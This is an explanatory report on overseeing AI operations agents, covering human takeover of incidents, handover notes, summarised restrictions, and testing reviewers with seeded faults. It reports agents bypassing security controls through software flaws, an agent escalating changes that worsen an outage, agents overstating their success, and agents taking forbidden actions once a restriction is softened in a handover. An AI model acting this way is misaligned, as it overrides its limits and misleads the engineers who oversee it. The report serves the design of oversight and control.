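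*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) is a reply to Tane. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't fix. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person, but Hochstein expects it to keep trying and make matters worse. People would then join late and have to understand the original fault, the agent's behaviour and the effects of its failed fixes all at once. They may even have to fight agents that are still making changes.

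Hochstein also doubts that better models will solve this. He expects their behaviour to become more complex and harder to predict, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used unknown software flaws to get past security controls. An engineer can usually guess what a colleague would have tried, but might not think to check whether an agent had done something like that.

Neither of them offers data on takeovers, but the benchmarks described earlier give Hochstein some support. One agent in SREGym tried more fixes when its diagnosis was wrong, and some agents in SRE-Marathon left users worse off than if they had done nothing. Agents also tend to overestimate their success, which makes them poor judges of when to call for help.

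Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read access and their noisiest alert, then count for two weeks how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a sensible test for routine alerts and takes little effort, but it provides little evidence about the incidents that worry Hochstein. If the alert fires 50 times in those two weeks and one firing in 100 comes from a serious, unfamiliar fault, there is a 61% chance that the test will include no such fault.

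Tane's argument is stronger for investigation, because an agent that only reads data can save an engineer a lot of work and do little damage, but Hochstein's is stronger once agents can make changes. A team could accept both arguments by letting the agent respond first but limiting its attempts. For example, the system would block further changes and page an engineer after two changes that don't help, or ten minutes without improvement. The limit should be enforced outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the agent detecting that it is stuck.

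### Five steps for a takeover

In another invented incident at the online shop, a slow database query makes checkout take six seconds at 03:00. The agent has permission to add servers, so at 03:05 it raises the number from 20 to 30. Each server keeps 20 database connections open, so 30 servers need 600, but the database accepts no more than 500. Five of the new servers can't connect, and about one order in six fails.

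The agent takes the failures as a sign of overload and creates a rule that adds five more servers every ten minutes while orders are failing. After the first addition, at 03:20, ten of the 35 servers have no connections and 29% of orders fail. By the time the agent pages an engineer at 03:25, adding servers has become a bigger problem than the slow query.

The engineer could take over in these five steps:

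1. **Stop new agent actions.** At 03:27 the engineer withdraws the agent's permission to change anything, using a switch at the gateway between the agent and its tools. This is safer than telling the agent to stop, because it works even if the agent ignores or misunderstands the message. The agent can still read data and answer questions.
2. **Establish what is still running.** Blocking the agent doesn't remove the rule it created, which will add five more servers at 03:30. The engineer lists unfinished commands, scheduled jobs and rules that the agent has set up, finds this one and disables it.
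3. **Leave one controller.** The engineer posts "I have control of checkout" in the incident channel, and a colleague confirms it. Other people and agents may investigate but must ask before changing anything. The engineer also checks whether any automatic rollback could reverse their changes.
4. **Reach a stable state.** The engineer removes the 15 added servers. The remaining 20 need 400 connections, so orders succeed again. Checkout still takes six seconds, but the shop can tolerate this for a while.
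5. **Diagnose.** The engineer starts with records from before 03:05, because later ones mix the original fault with the effects of the agent's changes. The agent can help with the search, but the engineer treats its diagnosis as one possible explanation.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interrupting an agent from taking over its work. They point out that both controls depend on what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abort them, finish the current step or reverse what it has done. Aborting isn't always safest, because stopping an agent halfway through moving orders to a new table could leave some orders in the old table and some in the new one.

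Stopping the agent can also stop work that was keeping the service running. If the agent has been restarting a leaking server every 20 minutes, someone has to continue the restarts until the team fixes the leak. The engineer should check the agent's recent repeated actions as well as its unfinished ones.

The third step addresses the confusion over the controls on Air France 447. Bainbridge cited research showing that a person needs to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, because otherwise the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

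Engineers need some understanding of what is wrong before they can reach a stable state, but often only enough to find the last state that worked and check that it is safe to return to. In this incident, undoing the agent's changes is enough. In the original checkout case, however, returning to the old version would have stopped all orders. If no earlier state is safe, the engineer might close the checkout for a few minutes and show customers a notice. Bainbridge similarly recommended shutting a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, well-practised responses can sometimes give engineers time to think, so these steps are worth rehearsing in drills.

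Nobody has tested this procedure with operations agents, and a longer one could do harm. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the training and procedures that experts usually recommend. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. An engineer who has just woken up can remember five short steps, but a 40-item checklist would take time they need to understand the incident.

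No procedure for taking back control helps if the damage takes seconds. Bainbridge argued that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that designers shouldn't build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In the shop's case, a fixed limit of 25 servers would have kept the agent within the database's 500 connections, and the engineer wouldn't have had to get up during the night.

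## Writing and receiving an incident handover

A handover transfers a task from one agent or person to another, along with responsibility for the task and the knowledge needed to do it. An engineer who takes over from an agent can reconstruct most of an incident from the logs, but a good note saves much of that work. The best evidence on handovers between people comes from hospitals. Several studies from 2026 examined handovers involving AI, but none included a handover to a person.

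### What the next person needs to know

Someone taking over an incident needs five things. In the 03:00 incident, where the agent kept adding servers until the database ran out of connections, they would have been:

- the current hypothesis and the evidence for it (the agent thought the service was overloaded)
- what is still uncertain (why the new servers couldn't connect to the database)
- what the agent has done and what is still running (it had gone from 20 servers to 35, and its rule would add five more at 03:30)
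- who owns what (who controls checkout now, and whom to call about the database)
- the next safe step (disabling the rule)

The actions still running are the most urgent, because they keep changing the system while the engineer reads.

The note should also include the reason the agent stopped. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a prototype in which a monitoring program hands a task to a person when the agent repeats the same call several times or takes too long. The person receives the history, any partial results and the reason for the handover. The agent succeeded in 83.6% of runs with the monitor and 75.8% without it. But only three of the 517 monitored runs led to a handover, and one of those succeeded, so handovers account for almost none of the difference.

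### The I-PASS method in hospitals

I-PASS is a method for handing over patients when hospital doctors change shifts. Each letter stands for one part of the handover, and each part has a rough equivalent in an incident handover.

| Letter | In a hospital | In an incident |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | How badly the fault affects customers, and whether it is getting worse |
| P | Patient summary: events so far, current assessment and plan | Symptoms, likely cause and changes so far |
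| A | Action list | Remaining tasks and who owns each one |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could happen next, and what to do if it does |
| S | Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor restates the main points | The engineer restates the situation before acting |

An on-call engineer has a lot in common with a doctor on night duty. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that doctors on night duty take on more patients, know few of them and have less supervision.

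*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the method in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train children's doctors. The study compared six months before the method was introduced with the same calendar months afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Harm that did not result from an error barely changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

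The trial had no separate control group, so another change at these hospitals could explain part of the drop. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all of them. Without the hospital that improved most, the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not fall significantly.

Along with the mnemonic, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handovers. The trial can't separate the effects of these parts, so an operations team that only adds five headings to its incident template shouldn't expect the same 23% reduction in errors.

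Later evidence is mixed. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of the 54 staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. But the records of almost 2,000 patients showed no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. These outcomes have many causes, so a modest improvement in handovers may not be visible in them. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a small before-and-after audit in Sudan, found improvements in every part of the handover.

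It is less clear whether people keep using the method. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says the benefits are clear for doctors in training, but long-term use by experienced doctors is an open question. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls continued compliance the method's most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Compliance should be easier to maintain with an operations agent, because software can block a note that has an empty field.

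### Handovers in control rooms

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handover strategies in records of 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of the strategies in at least one setting.

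Every handover observed in the study took place face to face, and the incoming person could ask questions. People usually looked over the displays and recent log entries around the time of the handover. The outgoing person stayed responsible until the briefing was finished, and the moment of transfer was easy to see. Ambulance dispatchers took over by plugging in their headphones, and one said that doing this too early was "almost insulting". At mission control, the two shifts overlapped for an hour, which gave the outgoing controller time to correct misunderstandings.

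Mission controllers also told their replacements where they stood on decisions that might be reopened. One thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during re-entry, and told the next controller this so that they could defend that view if the question came up again. Engineers should likewise record rejected fixes in the incident note. Otherwise the next engineer may see that nobody has tried an obvious rollback and approve it without knowing that a colleague rejected it.

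A handover can also expose mistakes, because the person taking over isn't yet attached to an explanation. In 16 shuttle handovers, 8 of the 75 questions were attempts to find errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" It could be useful for an engineer to ask an agent the same question about its diagnosis.

Patterson and colleagues did not see anyone read information back to confirm it or go through topics in the same order every time, although I-PASS depends on both. Both practices may still be useful. The study did not test how well any strategy worked, and most of its records came from research on other subjects. Face-to-face questions may also have caught the misunderstandings that a read-back would catch. An agent that pages a sleeping engineer has no shared control room or hour of overlap, so the written note has to make up for the missing conversation.

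### When one agent takes over from another

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work an agent has to repeat when it inherits an unfinished task. An agent using the model Qwen started 75 real software repairs. The researchers interrupted each repair at up to three points, such as after the first test result, which gave 181 handover points. Three models then each took over from every point four times, with a different kind of information each time, for a total of 2,172 runs.

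In the "repository only" condition, the next agent received the code as the first agent had left it, but no history. In each of the other three conditions, it also received one of the following: a raw trace of every action and result, a free-form summary, or a structured note. Software filled in some of the note's fields, including the changed files and the last test command, and the model filled in others, such as the remaining uncertainty, rollback notes and recommended next action.

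| What the next agent received | Tasks solved by Qwen / Gemma / Devstral | Median actions and results |
|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% | 99 / 49 / 175 |
| Raw trace | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% | 41 / 21 / 73 |
| Summary | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% | 53 / 33 / 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% | 55 / 39 / 125 |

Any record of the earlier work saved a lot of effort, but it helped less with solving the task. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains in solving the task from either the structured note or the summary could be due to chance. The two did about equally well, so fixed fields had no clear advantage for these models.

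In ten of the handover cases, the first agent had broken something that used to work. These cases are the most similar to an engineer taking over after several failed fixes. Three models attempted each case, giving 30 attempts per format. Calculated from the published percentages, the next agent succeeded in 16 attempts with the raw trace, 10 with the summary, 7 with the structured note and 4 with the repository alone. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a good reason to link every note to the full log.

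*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared structured notes with an equally long extract from the end of the log, using six models. The notes helped all six find the code relevant to a problem. They also helped five of the six continue an unfinished task, but the average score of the sixth, Kimi K2, fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100. On the unfinished tasks, all six scored highest with the complete history, so the notes had left out useful information.

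The end of a log is a poor substitute for a handover note because the important entry may be much earlier. In 217 of the 300 code problems, a relevant file appeared in the full history but not in the recent extract. An engineer who reads only the last screen of a long log could miss a failed test in the same way.

### How a firm restriction becomes a suggestion

A summary can state a fact but leave out what follows from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a document that still needs security approval. Each run had three steps, each done by a model: identifying the restriction, writing a handover, and choosing what to do next. The model doing the first step had identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 runs.

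The receiving agent never broke the restriction when the handover stated it in full. When the handover left the unresolved approval for that agent to deal with, 76.7% of notes no longer presented the restriction as binding, and the agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of restrictions and led to the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as "a formality", and the receiving agent asked to send the document.

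The researchers then tried to repair 64 handover notes, most of them badly weakened. Models acting on the unrepaired notes chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four things: a clear instruction to stop, the condition that has to be met first, the person who can resolve it, and a safe alternative. When they left out only the stop instruction, the rate was 7.0%. It stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other three.

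This result comes partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers told the receiving model to obey explicit restrictions and treat mere warnings as optional. A person might notice a missing approval and ask about it. Several handover conditions also put pressure on the writer, for example by emphasising a deadline. But incidents create the same pressure, and a tired engineer could easily read "there may be a compatibility concern" as permission to go ahead.

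The simplest protection is for software, rather than a model, to copy restrictions into the note word for word. Telling the receiving model to check for authorisation also worked, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the notes were still just as misleading for the next reader. That reader may be another agent, since Bilal and colleagues count handover notes among the records that contain important context for operations work.

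### Combining a report with system records

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined what people remembered with what a system had recorded. Thirteen students each played a game for ten minutes, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients, then wrote a report for whoever would take over. Software compared each report with the game's log, labelled where each fact came from, marked contradictions and wrote a combined version.

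The researchers estimated that the combined reports would save the next player a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. Reports based only on the log contained almost no false information, but they left out what the students had learned from conversations, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the log. Combining the two sources may therefore help less where logs are more complete.

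With an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, this process produced about a quarter as much false information as simply giving the model both sources and asking for a report. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the simple request did about as well as the full process. A team with a current model therefore probably doesn't need elaborate software to merge the two sources, but the source labels would still help an engineer decide what to check.

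Software should fill in the parts of an agent's handover note that cover what the agent did and what is still running, because the log is a better source for these than the agent. The agent has to supply its hypothesis and doubts, and the note should label them as the agent's own account.

In the I-PASS trial and the control rooms, people handed work over to other people. AI models received the work in the studies by KC and Budathoki, Li and colleagues, and Sun, Wang and colleagues. The study by Bishop and colleagues had no receiver, but it cites two studies in which hospital staff read handovers drafted by AI. In one, emergency department staff found omissions and misleading descriptions. In the other, a system used in several hospitals saved nurses time but required them to verify each draft. Neither of these two studies involved an agent that had changed a live system.

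### What each format loses

The raw trace did best in *Handoff Debt*, but a person couldn't use it as easily as a model could. It added about 80,000 characters to the task description, which would take an engineer roughly an hour to read. The structured note added fewer than 3,000, which would take about two minutes.

| Format | What it loses | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Priorities: failed attempts and useful evidence look alike | The failed test order is one line among thousands |
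| Free summary | Exact commands, warnings and the force of restrictions | "Do not run 5.1" becomes "5.1 may have compatibility issues" |
| Structured note | Anything that doesn't fit a field | The warehouse team's advice on quiet times for database work has nowhere to go |

KC and Budathoki found examples of each problem. In one task, only the agent with the raw trace succeeded. In another, only the agent with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's fix. In a third, the structured note left the test status unclear, and the agent using it failed while the agents with the summary or raw trace succeeded.

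An incident note could reasonably combine all three, with structured fields at the top, a few lines of free text and a link to the log. The free text is useful for advice, warnings and strategy, which made up about 35% of an average report in the game study. The researchers left these out of their scores, but the next player might have wanted them.

### Restating the situation and checking one fact

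Before acting, the engineer should restate the situation in a sentence or two to show whether they have understood the note. An engineer who has missed the database problem might write, "Checkout is slow and I'm about to roll back to 5.1", and a colleague could stop them. Agreeing with the note or clicking "acknowledge" would not expose that mistake.

The engineer should restate the handover to another person if one is awake. Sun, Wang and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured a user's beliefs over the evidence, so an agent might accept a wrong restatement. Posting the restatement in the incident channel at least gives other people a chance to object.

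Restating the note doesn't check whether it is correct. The agent may have misread the system, or something may have changed since it wrote the note. KC and Budathoki told the receiving agents to treat notes as history and verify important claims, yet some still trusted the first agent's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. The engineer should also check one key fact in the live system, ideally the one that would make the next step harmful if it were false.

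The note should include the query for this check. Bishop and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors relied on memory more often when information took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result. An engineer at 3 a.m. may check one fact but would probably skip a list of ten, although a single check won't catch every mistake. No study described here has measured how much either habit helps someone taking over from an agent.

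### Two notes for the checkout incident

Suppose that after rejecting the first rollback, the engineer approved the safer plan at 14:20, which was to make the "delivery_slot" column optional and then try version 5.1 on one server. The agent took server 7 out of use and installed 5.1 on it, but couldn't change the column because another process was using the orders table. It reached its limit of three attempts and gave up at 14:45. The first engineer had gone off shift at 14:30, so the agent paged a second engineer, who knew nothing about the incident.

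A poor note might look like this:

> Checkout has been slow since the 14:00 release. I tried several fixes, but the problem persists. Version 5.1 was faster, so a rollback should help, although there may be some schema compatibility concerns. Server 7 is out of service. The previous engineer approved the database change. I recommend further investigation.

It reads well and contains no invented facts, but it could cause a lot of trouble.

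| What the note says | What it could cause |
|---|---|
| A rollback "should help", with "some schema compatibility concerns" | The engineer rolls back all 20 servers, and the shop stops recording orders |
| "Server 7 is out of service" | The engineer puts it back to add capacity. It runs 5.1, so about one order in 20 fails |
| The engineer "approved the database change" | The new engineer assumes that the change has happened and that 5.1 is now safe |
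| "I tried several fixes" | The engineer repeats an attempt that will fail for the same reason |
| Nothing about a scheduled retry | The table changes while the engineer is working on something else |
| "I recommend further investigation" | Nobody calls the database team, who could find out what is using the table |

A good note adds the missing details and is specific enough for the engineer to act on:

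| Field | Entry at 14:45 |
|---|---|
| Situation | Orders are going through. Checkout takes three seconds and is not getting slower. |
| STOP | Do not let 5.1 handle customers' orders while the table requires "delivery_slot". 5.1 can't save orders without it. The database team can make the column optional. Until then, keep customers on 5.2. |
| Hypothesis | Something in 5.2 slows checkout. Traces support this (link). |
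| Still unknown | Which part of 5.2 is slow, and what is using the orders table. |
| Done | 14:16: engineer rejected a full rollback. 14:22: installed 5.1 on server 7, which receives no orders. 14:24, 14:34 and 14:44: tried to make the column optional and failed. |
| Still running | A job will try the column change again at 14:54. If it works, server 7 will start taking orders. |
| Owners | Checkout: you, once you accept. Orders table: database on-call engineer. The agent can now only read data. |
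| Next safe step | Disable the job, then ask the database on-call engineer what is using the table. |
| Check first | Does the table still require "delivery_slot"? (query) |
| Other advice | The warehouse team prefers database changes after 15:00, when fewer orders arrive. |

The STOP field contains all four pieces of information that the researchers restored in the experiment on restrictions. It comes near the top so an engineer who reads only the first two lines still learns not to roll back.

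At 14:47 the second engineer posts: "I have checkout. It's slow but orders work. I'm keeping 5.1 away from customers until the column is optional. I'm disabling the retry job and calling the database team." The query confirms that the table still requires "delivery_slot", and the engineer disables the job at 14:48, six minutes before it would have run again.

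## Testing whether oversight works and keeping reviewers able to do it

A team with good review bundles and handover notes still has to find out whether its reviewers catch harmful proposals. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other part of the workflow. It first rates how risky an agent would be without its controls, so a company can't call the agent low-risk just because somebody has to click "approve".

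### Why approval rates and override counts can't show quality

Suppose two engineers each review the same 100 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and each rejects 10. One rejects the 10 harmful proposals and the other rejects 10 sound ones. Both have a 90% approval rate and 10 overrides, but the first engineer made no mistakes and the second made 20.

Trends are just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 85% to 95% over six months, the agent may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests some warning signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers may no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect and can help a team decide where to look, but they don't prove inattention, because an engineer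 who approves restarts in ten seconds may know the servers well.

Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, modifications, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. Separate logs are more useful than a single approval rate, but someone still has to judge independently which decisions were right.

### Three measures and how to score them

Bilal and colleagues name three measures for studies of human oversight: handover success, intervention appropriateness and time to key evidence. The scoring rules below are one way to apply them.

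**Handover success** means the next person can continue handling the incident safely. Bilal and colleagues would judge a handover by whether someone else can recover the five things needed to take over, including the current hypothesis and the next safe step. A team can ask the receiver about all five, give a point for each correct answer, and separately record whether the receiver's first action was safe. In the checkout handover, the second engineer's message covered the retry job, the owners and the next step, but not the suspected cause or the open questions. The handover might score three out of five on that message alone, although the first action was right.

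**Intervention appropriateness** is the share of decisions that were reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Two experienced engineers should list the acceptable responses to each case before they learn what the reviewer did or how the case turned out. Otherwise, a reckless approval that happened to work would look like good judgement. For the first checkout rollback, the acceptable responses were to reject it, change it or take over. The sample must include approvals as well as overrides, because a reviewer's worst mistake may be failing to intervene.

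**Time to key evidence** is the time between a reviewer opening the request and opening the record that should decide it, such as the column list of the orders table. Suppose ten engineers review the rollback. Six open the list after 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 90 seconds, and four approve without opening it. An average of 44 seconds would be misleading because it leaves out those four. The team should report both the times and the share of reviewers who opened the record. It should also check the reviewers' decisions, since someone can open a record without understanding it.

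### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell harmful proposals from sound ones from their general willingness to reject. It assumes that every proposal makes the reviewer somewhat suspicious, and that harmful ones do so more on average, with some overlap. The reviewer rejects a proposal when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful and for sound proposals, measured in standard deviations:

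d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful proposals the reviewer rejects and F is the share of sound proposals they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For a reviewer who rejects 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of sound ones, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.1. A reviewer who rejects both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero.

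The next table shows three reviewers with the same d′ but different thresholds. The costs are for 80 sound and 20 harmful proposals, at $5,000 per false rejection.

| Threshold for rejecting | Harmful rejected | Sound rejected | Total cost if a miss costs $95,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: only when very suspicious | 50% | 1.7% | $957,000 | $57,000 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | $420,000 | $60,000 |
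| Low: at slight suspicion | 95% | 32% | $221,000 | $131,000 |

A high threshold is over-trust if the proposals are database changes that could cost $95,000 each, while a low threshold is under-trust if they are restarts that do little harm when they fail. To correct either problem, the team could tell reviewers how much harm each kind of mistake does, so that they adjust their threshold to the kind of action. Better evidence is a less obvious remedy, because all three reviewers are equally good at telling good proposals from bad ones.

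The earlier example of a general campaign for more trust or more caution works the same way. Whichever message the manager sent, d′ stayed between 1.1 and 1.2, and only the better check raised it, to 2.1.

A simpler score would be H minus F. Bilal and colleagues propose a similar score for agents: the rate at which an agent stops when it has too little evidence, minus the rate at which it stops when it has enough. They recommend reporting both rates alongside the difference, which can hide poor performance on one of them. For the three reviewers in the table, H minus F is 0.48, 0.70 and 0.63, so they appear to differ in skill when they differ only in their thresholds.

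d′ depends on the assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real reviewers. It also needs a fair number of cases. With 30 harmful and 70 sound proposals, a d′ of 2.1 has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.8. If a reviewer catches every harmful proposal in a small sample, the formula gives an infinite result, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly.

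### Seeded faults in real work

To calculate any of these rates, a team has to know which proposals were harmful. In everyday work it often doesn't, because a harmful proposal that reviewers approve may go unnoticed, and nobody carries out the proposals they reject. Seeded tests avoid this problem by adding cases with known answers.

Airport security uses this method. Software inserts a fake image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to flag it, and the software then reveals that it was a test. This measures how well screeners detect threats during their normal work, with its usual boredom and interruptions. It also gives them feedback and shows them threat images more often, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

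An operations team could likewise add faulty proposals to its reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded faults, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval is roughly 63% to 90%. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to more than one in three.

If six engineers each get one seeded fault a week, the team has 30 results after five weeks. Estimating the share of faults they catch to within five percentage points would take about 250 results, or ten months of testing, and by then the agent and some of the engineers would probably have changed. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% is more practical, since about 80 cases from before the fall and 80 from after it would usually be enough.

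Scores for individual engineers are much less reliable. An engineer who catches four out of five faults scores 80%, with an interval of 38% to 96%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, rotation or retraining, and describe such misses as direct evidence of degraded judgement. A single miss is weaker evidence than that, because even a fully alert reviewer who catches 80% of faults misses one in five. The same reviewer would miss two in a row only 4% of the time, so two consecutive misses would be a better reason to suggest a break.

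The variety of cases also matters. Thirty copies of the missing-column fault would show only whether engineers had learned to check for missing columns. A better set would add a wrong target, an out-of-date graph, an unsafe canary plan and a rollback plan that can't restore the earlier state. It should also include sound proposals that look odd, because otherwise reviewers could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

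### Realism, consent and the risk to production

Bilal and colleagues rank tests of agents by realism, from written questions through replays of past cases and isolated copies of a system to live trials. The same ranking suits tests of reviewers. An engineer who spots a schema problem in a quiz has the necessary knowledge, but might still miss one at the end of a long shift. Replays are closer to real work, provided the engineers don't remember the incident. Bilal and colleagues warn that incident records contain many near-duplicates, which can make an agent look better than it is. Near-duplicates could inflate reviewers' results too, so the team should change details of the replayed incidents, such as the version, the table and sometimes the right answer.

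Planting test faults in live work is the most realistic option, but if the test includes invented log lines, other engineers and the agent itself may act on them. If the invented evidence appears only in the bundle, a careful reviewer who checks the live system will find that it doesn't match. It is safer to put the fault in the proposal and leave the system alone. For example, a proposal to delete a staging volume could give the ID of a production one. A reviewer could then catch the mistake by checking the real infrastructure records.

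Unlike a false image in an X-ray, a test proposal could do serious harm if anyone carried it out, for example by deleting data. The tool gateway should therefore have no way to execute test proposals, even if a reviewer approves them. The system should also reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, because an engineer who sees that an approved command has had no effect might run it by hand. Tests shouldn't run during a live incident, because they would take attention away from customers' real problems.

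The team should tell reviewers in advance that it uses seeded tests, what it records and who will see the results, but not when a test will come. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Engineers whose pay depends on their catch rate may reject every doubtful proposal, or warn each other when a test appears. Reporting results only for the whole team largely avoids these problems, and loses little information because individual scores are so imprecise.

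### Evidence of skill loss

Someone who rarely diagnoses faults may become worse at judging an agent's diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long-term AI use to weaker skills, less critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain areas.

The essay result is weak evidence of skill loss, because people may use their brains differently while a tool is helping them and still be able to write without it. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with people who had not used it. Without such a study of engineers who use operations agents, the size of the effect in their work is unknown.

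Mitchell and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern that newcomers may never learn the skill. Bilal and colleagues expect junior operators to benefit from an agent's guidance but to be less able to detect plausible errors. An agent could therefore make a new engineer look competent on routine incidents while leaving them unprepared for the ones it can't solve.

Fatigue can look like skill loss but needs a different remedy. Rest may help a reviewer who approves carelessly after 50 requests, but it won't restore the skill of an engineer who hasn't investigated a database lock for a year. Seeded tests can help tell the two problems apart. If the catch rate falls during each shift and recovers by the next, the team should shorten its review sessions. If it falls from month to month even at the start of shifts, the engineers probably need more practice, unless the test cases have become harder.

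### Manual practice and incident replay

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the earlier example of six engineers and 100 incidents a month, the agent resolves 90, which leaves each engineer only one or two. If each engineer also handled one routine incident a week by hand, the team would handle about 24 of those 90.

This practice may make customers wait longer for a repair. To limit the delay, the team can choose minor incidents and let the agent investigate in the background, so that it can step in after a fixed time. Afterwards, the engineer can compare their diagnosis with the agent's. The team can also record how quickly and accurately engineers work alone during these exercises, which is the most direct way to find out whether their skills are declining.

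In incident replay, the team saves the logs, metrics and traces from a past incident and asks an engineer to work through it as if it were happening, without disrupting service for customers. Bilal and colleagues suggest replay training, manual exercises and audits as possible ways to limit skill loss. In the audits, people reconstruct the cause of a problem and the reasons for a change.

A replay can include situations too dangerous to create in production. At the online shop, engineers could practise the 03:00 incident, in which a leftover rule kept adding servers after the agent had lost its permissions. Another replay could show them a confident but wrong diagnosis from the agent. Some should show a correct one, or engineers will learn only to distrust the agent. A replay of saved data can't respond to new commands, so practising a takeover requires a working copy of the system.

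Practising without the agent seems a sensible precaution even though skill loss hasn't been proven, because it also helps new engineers learn the system. But nobody has measured how much practice is enough. A team could start with one exercise per engineer a month and add more if performance without the agent gets worse.

### Rotation, workload limits and the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that spread high-stakes or long-running oversight across several people. They suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. In an operations team, rotating people between systems can be risky, because an engineer who has just moved to payments may not know which services depend on the orders table. Alternating a week of reviewing with a week of repair work on the same system would vary engineers' work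 while keeping them on a system they know.

Limiting approvals per shift would address the decline in Anthropic's study, where testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The right limit for an operations team is unknown, and the team's own seeded tests are the best guide. The team also needs a plan for requests that arrive after a reviewer reaches the limit. Sending them to a second engineer is safe, but approving them automatically would defeat the purpose of the limit.

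Reviewers also need to find the work worth doing well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as checking borderline cases or answers where the AI was likely to be weak.

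The participants wanted to clearly understand their responsibilities, understand the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. An on-call engineer, for example, might contribute by improving the list of required checks after finding a new kind of fault. The workshops explored what people wanted from an interface, so they can't show whether meeting these needs helps people catch more errors.

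Incentives can undo these measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating reviewers from people who benefit when the AI's output is approved. If the online shop judges its on-call engineers only by how quickly incidents end, they have a reason to approve the first plausible fix. Full separation is difficult during an incident, because the engineer who knows the service best usually also wants it working again. The shop could at least stop penalizing engineers for time spent waiting for a required test.

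### Do agents push people out of the loop?

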